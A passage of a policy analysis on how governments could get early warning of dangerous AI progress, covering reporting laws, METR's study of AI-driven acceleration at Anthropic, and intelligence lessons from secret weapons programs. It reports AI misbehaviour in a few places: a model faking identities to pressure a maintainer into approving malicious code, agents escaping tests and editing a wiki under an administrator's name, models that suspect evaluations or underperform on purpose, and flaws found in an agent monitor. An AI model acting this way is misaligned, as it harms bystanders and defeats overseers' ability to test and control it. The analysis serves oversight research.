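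| California's SB 53 (in force) | No | Summary of risks every three months, not beforehand | Public report by release | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | Much as in California | Much as in California | 72 hours |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Yes, including plans | Test results, whether or not the model was on sale | No separate notice | No separate duty |

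The proposed six-month horizon, plus 6 months of training and testing, would have given the government a lead time of up to 12 months. If it needed 6 months to interpret a sign and 9 to act, it would still have been 3 months late. If it needed only 1 month to act, it would have had 5 months to spare, but it would have been a month late if it learned of the project only when the run began, as it might under the AI Act.

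Reporting requirements work only if developers comply. A regulator can check a company's report against satellite images and chip sales, which might expose an undeclared data center. It would be much harder to catch a company that declared all its hardware but left out one training run.

### Bills before the US Congress

In early December 2026, Congress was considering three major AI proposals, none of which is law. The AI policy publication Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

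Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. That requirement could protect the public from a dangerous product, but the company might already have been using the model for months before its release.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could learn about a model while it was still in training. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. However, most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in mid-2028. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect that AI will already be able to replace the best human AI researchers by then.

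### Eleven weeks of access to Anthropic

The best example so far of what evaluators can learn inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the study from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyze the data.

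METR's access had limits. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, and METR had not yet reached a conclusion about the split.

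METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast it had risen since.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's test scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyze the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
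| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment, including evidence METR could not publish | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |

Anthropic made progress at 1.9 times its earlier pace, or almost two years' worth in one year. These results cover well-specified tasks with gradable answers, so nobody knows how far they carry over to more open-ended work. Not everyone on the team agreed on the overall figure. Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger than it was.

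Data on unreleased models made the trend much clearer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. That explanation is hard to maintain once the newer internal models are included. METR knew when most of Anthropic's staff could first use each of these models, so it could put released and unreleased models on one timeline.

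But Anthropic had already published an estimate of about 1.7 times with an earlier model, so access to more recent data raised the main figure only to 1.9. The access probably revealed more about why progress had sped up and whether anything was about to slow it down.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but it was very uncertain about that figure. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, but now tried far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated that AI sped up their own work by a factor of about 12 on average, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

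A twelvefold speedup for individuals is compatible with a doubling for the company. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project. If training compute grows at its usual rate, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power does not change, labor has to become 4 to 9 times as productive. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate to about 10 times.

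Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that the computing power for experiments probably did change. A company whose researchers can suddenly test many more ideas has a strong reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses this formula:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

To make software progress 2.5 times as fast with no extra compute, labor would have to become 5.3 times as productive. If R&D compute also doubled relative to its earlier trend, labor would only have to become 3 times as productive. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%. METR's confident finding was about training compute, so it does not contradict him.

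The disagreement affects both warning and regulation. If extra experiments explain much of the acceleration, tracking a company's R&D compute would give outsiders a useful sign of it, and a government could slow progress by limiting that compute. If AI labor explains most of it, a company could speed up a great deal on the hardware it already has.

### What the public could not see

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions and mark where a redaction mattered, but it could not publish its estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measurements, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers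 cannot check this finding without the redacted details.

Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers speed up. This is plausible, and it is also a safety argument for people who worry about a race. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". A government could see the evidence without publishing it, and Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

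Anthropic's August risk report shows how much a redaction can change what readers learn. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said an overall speedup above 2 seemed plausible, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. It judged that the report had understated the acceleration, and that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

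Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2, only slightly above 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" reach the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On November 10, five days after METR's report, Anthropic's amended securities filing said the company had reached that threshold, based on what it expected from future models. If METR is right about July, the public found out almost four months late.

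In May, METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's February report, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey.

### Whether invited evaluators can act as a check

METR's work suggests that inside access can save a lot of time. The earlier examples allowed six months to interpret a sign, while METR published less than three months after its first day of access. Suppose a dangerous capability arrives six months into a training run. A prepared government that got such an assessment within three months of the start of the run, and acted within another month, would have two months to spare. This is the first example in which a warning that begins with the training run leaves any time to spare. It may be too optimistic, because METR had only one question to answer and still could not narrow its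 answer beyond a range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace.

METR's terms of access have improved. For an October review of another part of the August report, its staff saw only Anthropic's internal version of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says that Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. For the November assessment, METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people got company equipment and desks. Anthropic can still require redactions.

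Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, many social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. An accountant with such ties to a client, Gyges argues, would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR is fairly open about these problems. It disclosed that one member of the November team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticized redactions.

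The November assessment is some evidence against the strongest version of this criticism, because METR published conclusions that embarrassed its host. The point about authority still applies, because a company that wanted to hide an intelligence explosion could end the arrangement. Outsiders would then learn only that the evaluators had left, which would be a vague warning.

Even fully independent evaluators would have trouble knowing what to look for. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A safety evaluator has to rely on judgment much more than an accountant, who can check a company's books against agreed standards. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish their evidence so that other researchers can examine it.

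Some access exposes problems more directly. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR published their findings on October 22, but Bot Mutiny reports that they describe the system as it was on or before July 21. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working system.

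### Government tests before release

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests some frontier models before their developers release them. Its staff can check directly whether a model can do dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer network, instead of inferring its abilities from published scores. Developers give this access voluntarily.

The tests usually come late, when a company may already be using the model for its own research. METR described this danger in a January 2025 note, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Testing just before release can still give timely warning of capabilities that are dangerous mainly in the hands of customers, such as helping a novice make a weapon, but it gives no warning if the dangerous capability is helping to build better AI.

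Foreign developers might not offer access. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a similar body in the Commerce Department, published its tests of three DeepSeek models in September 2025, when anyone could already download the models.

Testers can discover behavior they weren't looking for. Bot Mutiny reports that during one of the UK institute's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities and used them to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. It learned something important about the model's behavior, but the test put the maintainer, who had not agreed to take part, at some risk.

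The results are also becoming harder to interpret. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK institute reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example by giving it a chance to deceive them. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, good results are weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

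Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of cases when it does not suspect a test and never does when it suspects one. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, the measured rate is:

0.04 × 5% = 0.2%

An evaluator who ran 100 trials would have an 82% chance of seeing no misbehavior. They would need about 1,500 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, compared with 59 if the model never suspected a test. These figures are a worst case, because a model that considers the possibility of a test may decide that the situation is real, or behave the same either way. But evaluators can't tell from good behavior alone which of these happened.

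This problem affects tests of ability less, because a model can't fake a skill it lacks. A high score is therefore still good evidence that a capability exists. But a model could deliberately do badly, so a low score is now weaker evidence that the capability is absent.

### Learning about escaped agents afterwards

When AI agents broke out of their test environments in 2026, regulators found out only afterwards, sometimes much later. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on tasks. By May 26 they were editing under an administrator's name. The public heard about it in early September, though OpenAI had apparently known for many months.

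The European Commission then had to ask the companies what had gone wrong. By mid-October it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). In early December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

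Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself or through experts it appoints, restrict a model's sale, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much stronger than METR's, because they don't depend on a company's permission. But some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing done before a model goes on the market. If they are right, the Commission's powers would begin only at release, after many of the events it would most want to know about.

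Incident reporting laws may miss such events too. In California, a model that escapes its developer's control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside an evaluation and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Agents that took over an obscure wiki during a test might meet neither condition. Yet near misses are among the most useful early warnings a government could get, because they show what a model can do before it has done serious harm.

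### Amodei's waiting periods

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed giving evaluators more time. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to slow down and let evaluators work inside their companies. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for US legislation, including risk assessments, outside tests, evaluators inside every frontier company and government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

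During the wait, a new model would exist but would not yet be speeding up research on its successor. If evaluators got access on the first day and took 11 weeks, as METR did at Anthropic, a 90-day wait would leave the government 13 days to act. A 60-day wait would end before the evaluators had finished. Evaluators who already worked inside the company could probably move faster, since they would already know how it measures progress.

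A wait would also delay the next model, but by less than the length of the wait, because research would continue with the older model. If the new model made research one and a half times as fast, the work staff did during a 90-day wait would have taken 60 days with its help, so the wait would delay the next model by 30 days. Over three generations of models, that would add about three months of lead time.

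Anthropic has started with smaller steps. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. It has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, while smaller-scale research continues. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A rule restricting the use of AI in research might postpone them longer than a rule delaying a single training run, but nobody has tested either.

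Others object to who is making the proposal. Karpf (2026), responding to the September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should police itself and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026), meaning that regulation would serve the companies it was supposed to control. A wait that applied to every company might help the current leader keep its position, but the leader would also give up the most, since it has the strongest model to leave idle. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

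Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to keep its export controls while coordinating with China on safety. An American law could require evaluators and waiting periods only for companies under US jurisdiction. Governments would still have to rely on their own intelligence agencies to learn about another government's secret program.

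## How early secret weapons programs were discovered

Intelligence agencies have searched for other countries' secret weapons programs since the 1940s, and their record gives some idea of how much warning they could provide of a secret AI project. In the table, lead time is the time from the first known detection to the first weapon test or, for Syria and Iran, to when the plant was nearly ready or began operating. Agencies may have detected some of these programs earlier than they have admitted.

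| Program | Start | First known detection | Completion or exposure | Source of the detection | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, as seen from Moscow | 1942, after British work from 1940 | Second half of 1941 | First test, July 1945 | Spies in Britain | 3½ to 4 years |
| Soviet atomic bomb | Late 1942 or early 1943 | June 1945 to February 1946 | First test, August 1949 | Reports on German scientists | 3½ to 4 years |
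| Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons program | About 1974 | October 1989 | Russian admission, 1992 | A defector | None |
| Iraq's nuclear program | Early 1980s | 1991 (its extent) | Exposed in 1991, unfinished | Inspections after the Gulf War | Unknown |
| Syrian reactor | About 2001 | 2006 (the building), 2007 (its purpose) | Destroyed in September 2007, nearly finished | Satellite images, then photographs from inside | 1 to 1½ years, or about 6 months |
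| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | About 2000 | By August 2002 | First enriched uranium, April 2006 | Intelligence agencies and an Iranian opposition group | At least 3½ years |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | About 2006 | Before September 2009 | Enrichment from about the end of 2011 | Western intelligence | At least 2 years |
| India's 1998 tests | Spring 1998 | May 11, 1998 | Tests on May 11 and 13 | India's own announcement | None |

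Half of these lead times are longer than the 15 months assumed earlier for interpreting a sign and acting on it. But they start when somebody learned that a program existed, and agencies with years of notice still made serious mistakes. They missed some programs entirely, misjudged the progress of others, and sometimes knew what a country could do but failed to predict when it would do it.

### Programs that nobody saw

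The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organization. It set up Biopreparat soon after signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but provided for no inspections. In 1979, anthrax from a military laboratory killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a weapons program, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. Western governments learned what Biopreparat was doing only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in October 1989. By then it had been running for about 15 years and had already developed weapons.

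Iraq hid its nuclear weapons program next to buildings that inspectors visited regularly. Western intelligence agencies suspected that Iraq wanted a bomb, but *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that they discovered the nearly successful program only because a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991. Under the standard agreements of the time, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked the nuclear material that a country declared and did little to look for secret sites. One explanation is that the negotiators had expected national intelligence agencies to find such sites and report them.

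The Syrian reactor shows how much time can pass between seeing a building and understanding it. US intelligence officials said in 2008 that construction had begun in 2001 and that they had found the building in satellite images by 2006. Its builders had hidden the reactor's shape behind extra walls and a false roof, and they piped in cooling water from the Euphrates, so the site had no cooling tower. Analysts could not be confident about the building's purpose until 2007, when they obtained photographs taken inside. Israel bombed the reactor about six months later. Interpretation therefore took about a year, twice the 6 months assumed earlier, but a government willing to use force can act faster than the assumed 9 months.

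### Known programs that moved faster than expected

The Soviet Union learned about work on the atomic bomb very early. According to a US Energy Department history, the first alert probably came from British discussions of a July 1941 report on how to build one. The historian John Earl Haynes told the Nuclear Museum that a major source was John Cairncross, a Soviet spy who was private secretary to the minister overseeing the British work. Until then, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*, Soviet officials had assumed that nobody could build such a weapon in the foreseeable future.

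The warning had little effect at first, and Soviet leaders took more than a year to respond. Cook writes in *Radioactive Leak* that Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, thought the reports were probably a trick to make the Soviet Union waste money on a scientific dead end. Stalin started a small program in late 1942 or early 1943, according to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. By then, physicists such as Flyorov were also pressing for one. The program's scientific leader still complained that it had too little support.

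Information about the project also leaked in the United States, but not enough to expose it to the public. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) reports that unauthorized disclosures led to more than 1,500 investigations.

American intelligence later made a different mistake about the Soviet bomb, by overestimating how long it would take to build. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), an article in the CIA's own journal, shows that American intelligence knew a good deal about the program. By February 1946 it had located a group of German nuclear scientists at a research site on the Black Sea. That October, the CIA's predecessor estimated that the Soviet Union would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. Over the next two years, the estimates became more precise but less accurate. In July 1948 analysts gave mid-1953 as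 the most probable date, and the first test took place 14 months later.

Analysts had based their estimate of when the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb largely on its uranium supply. The country had little high-grade ore, according to prewar geological surveys, and Western export controls limited its access to equipment. The analysts also assumed that Soviet scientists would take about as long as the Americans had. But the Soviet scientists had help from spies and German experts, and they already knew that a bomb could work.

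Evidence from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, contradicted the uranium estimate. The plant was making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. American officials set out to learn how much calcium the plant would make, where it would go and which ordinary industries used it, according to a first-hand account released by the CIA. In early 1947, a source reported shipments of 30 tons a month. That was at least 70 times the American rate of production, and enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. Shipping papers confirmed that some of the calcium was going to a Soviet uranium plant.

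The analysts trusted the geological evidence and concluded that the program must be going badly. Even their worst-case estimate, made in June 1947, put the first bomb no earlier than January 1950, four months after the actual test. Steury suggests that they were scientists used to hard data who distrusted secret sources. They were also busy with other subjects, and none of the roughly 80 estimates their office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to atomic energy.

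An agency that estimates a rival's AI progress from the chips the rival is known to have could make the same mistake. If it thinks a country has too few chips to train a frontier model, it may dismiss a report that the country has trained one, when it should doubt its chip count instead.

The United States discovered the first Soviet atomic test from radioactive dust, which an American plane collected on a flight from Japan to Alaska on September 3, 1949, five days after the explosion. Burr (2009), a historian at the National Security Archive, notes that this was the 112th alert from the American detection system, and that natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111. On September 20, three days before President Truman announced the test, CIA analysts who were not in contact with the detection effort repeated their estimate that the Soviet Union would most probably have its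 first bomb in mid-1953.

The United States still misunderstood how the Soviet Union had made the bomb. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* describes a secret 1951 paper about Soviet production of heavy water, which one type of reactor needs to make plutonium. The CIA did not know that Soviet scientists had chosen a reactor that uses graphite instead.

### Known programs whose timing agencies missed

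British intelligence followed India's nuclear work closely for years. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, a comparison of intelligence assessments based on declassified documents, recounts that in 1969 British analysts promised ministers six months' warning of a test in the atmosphere and longer for a full-scale underground test, but said India could prepare a simple demonstration at short notice and probably hide the preparations for a while. In December 1973 they wrote that India was "very well placed to make a simple device". India exploded one underground five months later, and ministers had not received six months' warning.

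In 1995, American satellites spotted preparations at India's nuclear test site. American diplomats confronted Indian officials with the evidence, and India did not test. But the confrontation also helped India learn what the satellites could see. In 1998, its engineers did much of the work at night and put equipment back in its usual place by morning. The party that had just won the election had openly promised to make India a nuclear power, yet American officials learned of that year's first tests from India's announcement.

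India could prepare its nuclear tests quickly because it already had the devices and the site. A company that already has its data centers and a strong base model is in a similar position. A government that acts on a warning sign may also be unable to rely on that sign next time, as happened to the United States after 1995.

### False alarms

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. Their inspectors then searched the country for more than a year, found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, and concluded that the nuclear program had ended in 1991.

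Part of the evidence cited for an Iraqi nuclear weapons program was a purchase of aluminum tubes. CIA analysts thought Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium, while Energy Department experts correctly thought they were for ordinary rockets. Purchases of AI chips would be ambiguous in this way far more often, since nearly every buyer has a legitimate use for them.

Iraq had also misled inspectors before 1991, so its denials were hard to believe. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* adds that Iraq probably kept its weapons programs ambiguous to deter Iran. The agencies had badly underestimated Iraq once, and their overestimate in 2002 was probably in part a reaction to that. A government surprised by one AI project might overreact to the next in the same way.

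The harm a false alarm does depends on how people respond to it. The 111 false alerts before September 1949 led to some extra flights and laboratory work, while the false alarm about Iraq contributed to a war. An observer can therefore tolerate many false alarms about AI projects if the first response is an easy check, such as another satellite image or a request to inspect.

### How often agencies are right

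Famous cases are a poor sample, because legislatures and journalists investigate failures more than successes. Alex Bollfrass, a nuclear security researcher, therefore compared how accurately American, British and German intelligence assessed foreign nuclear programs during the Cold War. He reported in Good Authority that American and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, while the continental European agencies were wrong about half the time. He also reported that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s.

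Miller's *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examined nearly 200 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether other countries intended to get nuclear weapons. Close to 80% of those that could be tested were correct. The assessments were highly inaccurate in the late 1950s but highly accurate in the 1960s, and Miller concludes that the intelligence agencies learned from their early failures. If so, assessments of AI projects may be least reliable in the first years, and fast progress in AI may leave little time to improve them.

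These percentages measure the accuracy of assessments, which can be high even if an agency misses many programs. Suppose an agency assesses 100 countries, 10 of which have a secret program. If it finds five of the programs and raises no false alarms, its assessments are 95% accurate even though it missed half of the programs. None of these studies measures how long agencies took to discover a program.

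Baker cites a count of seven countries that pursued nuclear weapons after promising not to under the Non-Proliferation Treaty: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. The IAEA's ordinary inspections missed secret work in all of them except North Korea, where the first inspections showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared. That gives a rough detection rate of one in seven, which is poor, but these inspections were not designed to find secret facilities.

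Researchers also disagree about which way agencies usually err. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* notes that earlier studies of American forecasts had mostly found overestimates. An abstract of *Misunderestimation* (2006) describes the American record as uneven, with errors in both directions. The findings probably differ partly because the studies measure different things. An agency can overestimate how many countries will seek a bomb while underestimating the progress of those that do.

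*Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* compared assessments of India and Argentina and found that agencies did not habitually exaggerate unless they expected an arms race. Many American and Chinese officials already think of AI as a race, so agencies may be more likely to exaggerate about AI. The study also found that more information about a country's intentions did not necessarily make assessments more accurate.

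### Programs that nobody has discovered

Like Grimes's sample of exposed secrets, these figures leave out the cases that nobody discovered. If seven programs are known and each had a 70% chance of becoming public, there were probably about ten in all, or about 20 if the chance was 35%. Nobody knows the right percentage. Lead times have the same bias, since the table omits programs that were never detected and so gave no warning.

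Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programs have stayed secret. First, a bomb deters enemies and brings prestige only if others know about it, so most countries that built one announced it. Of the ten countries widely thought to have built one, only Israel and South Africa were slow to tell the public. Second, new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid.

The first reason is weaker for AI. A system that finds flaws in a rival's networks or speeds up its owner's research is useful even if nobody else knows about it, and often more useful that way. Secret AI projects could therefore be less likely than secret nuclear programs to eventually become known.

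### Baker's comparison with AI

Baker did his research mainly as a contractor for OpenAI. He reviewed how countries have checked each other's compliance with three kinds of nuclear agreement and asked whether similar checks could work for AI.

| Agreement | Strongest system of checks | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on acquiring nuclear weapons | IAEA inspections under an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more access to undeclared sites | Found undeclared activities in Iran; no known major failure |
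| Limits on American and Soviet or Russian weapons | Declarations, satellites and on-site inspections | The United States detected a banned Russian missile |
| Bans on nuclear tests | About 300 sensor stations around the world | Detected all six of North Korea's known tests |

The strongest system of each kind has had no known major failure, although weaker earlier systems had. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because few countries are known to have tried to cheat under the strongest systems. A system that caught only half of all cheats would still have a 12.5% chance of catching three out of three. The IAEA itself is sometimes unsure whether a country has undeclared activities. In 2021, it was still evaluating this for 60 of the 132 countries with an Additional Protocol in force.

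Baker thinks that the main foreseeable difficulties with agreements on AI training that uses thousands of specialized chips could be reduced to ones that governments have managed before. For example, companies and governments would worry about revealing secrets, but the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors stand close to missiles with the sensitive parts covered. He suggests that AI chips could keep hard-to-alter records of their activity, which inspectors could check without seeing the model.

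His optimism depends on two preparations. Engineers would have to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data. Governments would also have to set up an incomplete system early, with legal powers they could expand quickly once they had the political will. Nuclear inspections grew this way, from research reactors to all declared facilities and then, after the discovery of Iraq's secret program, to undeclared ones.

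The comparison is weakest on timing. Standard inspections of all declared material began in the early 1970s, and the Additional Protocols followed only in the late 1990s, about 25 years later. If AI able to replace the best researchers arrives in 2027, as some forecasters expect, governments will not have that long to learn from a failure. Baker's argument also assumes that countries have agreed to inspections, so it offers little help against a country that refuses them.

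Bollfrass's results do support Baker on one point. Intelligence assessments tended to be better where IAEA inspections were stricter, even when inspectors checked only open facilities, because their presence makes secret work harder to hide. Inspectors of AI projects might help foreign intelligence agencies in the same way.

### Where chips differ from uranium

Nuclear monitoring concentrates on uranium and plutonium, which are fairly rare and radioactive, because getting enough of the right kind is the hardest part of making a bomb. Designing and assembling the weapon is easier, and Allison and Herzog (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that this work can take place in small laboratories where outsiders are unlikely to notice it. Similarly, AI hardware is much easier to see than the later work on a model.

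Observers can also use the amount of nuclear material a country has to estimate roughly how many bombs it could make. For decades, the IAEA has treated 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one. By contrast, the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. If the plutonium needed for a bomb fell by two-thirds every year, as compute does when efficiency triples annually, it would drop below 1 kilogram within two years, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller amounts.

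Nuclear work is also easier for inspectors to detect than AI work. Enrichment scatters tiny particles of uranium, and the IAEA found such particles at three undeclared sites in Iran. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* notes that nothing physical would distinguish permitted computations from forbidden ones at a data center. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that border guards cannot detect chips by radiation. A stolen AI model is also easier to use than a stolen bomb design, because it requires only enough chips to run it rather than plutonium.

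Nuclear and AI programs also differ in the number of legitimate sites. Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* lists 253 plants capable of enrichment, including closed ones, compared with the 335 to 1,325 large data centers estimated earlier. Bollfrass found that agencies were less accurate about nuclear programs that were large and complex, also produced energy, or relied heavily on imports. Many AI projects are large, commercial and dependent on imported chips, which suggests they would be hard to assess too.

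Hidden AI hardware could also sit beside a legitimate user of power, much as Iraq's secret program sat beside declared buildings. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminum smelter to check that nobody has turned one into a data center. *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (National Academies, 2005) similarly describes knowing where to look as the main problem in finding undeclared stocks. It adds that if every declared weapon had a tag, a single untagged one would prove a violation. A register of chips could work the same way.

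In some ways AI hardware is easier to control than nuclear material. Baker notes that fewer companies can make advanced chips than can mine or process uranium. Large clusters are also expensive and hard to move. Based on Epoch AI's figure for data center costs, the hardware and buildings for a run with about 107,000 H100s, the number calculated earlier for 10²⁷ FLOP in four and a half months, would cost roughly $4 billion. The chips would fit into trucks, but the operator would need another building ready with cooling and more than 100 megawatts of power. A government that found such a site would have a good chance of keeping track of it, but the nuclear record suggests that judging what the people inside were about to achieve would be much harder.

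## What intelligence agencies can learn about foreign AI projects

To find out what an AI project is about to achieve, a foreign intelligence agency can try to read staff messages, break into the project's computers or recruit someone who works there. It may then get test results and plans that nobody could infer from satellite images, chip sales or published papers. But an agency usually has to know that a project exists before it can spy on it, so these methods are better for following known projects than for finding secret ones.

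### What each method could reveal

| Method | Does the project exist? | What is it for? | How close is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified satellite images | Yes, if the site is large | Rarely | Rarely |
| Intercepted communications | Often, through suppliers and contractors | Often | Sometimes |
| Intrusion into networks | Only if the agency knows where to look | Usually | Often |
| Recruited staff | Yes, if they know about it | Usually | Often, if they work on the model |

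Spy satellites may take sharper or more frequent pictures than commercial ones, but they show only the outside of a building. Intercepted messages can show that somebody is ordering chips or power for an unannounced project, and messages between managers could reveal its purpose. Messages are less reliable evidence of a project's progress, because people exaggerate their results to their bosses and complain about the work to their friends.

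An intruder in a developer's network might find training records and internal test scores. METR had permission to study such data at Anthropic and could question employees, yet its estimate of the speedup remained rough. An agency with stolen files and nobody to explain them would probably do worse. A recruited researcher could explain the files and answer questions, but the agency would have to decide whether to believe that person.

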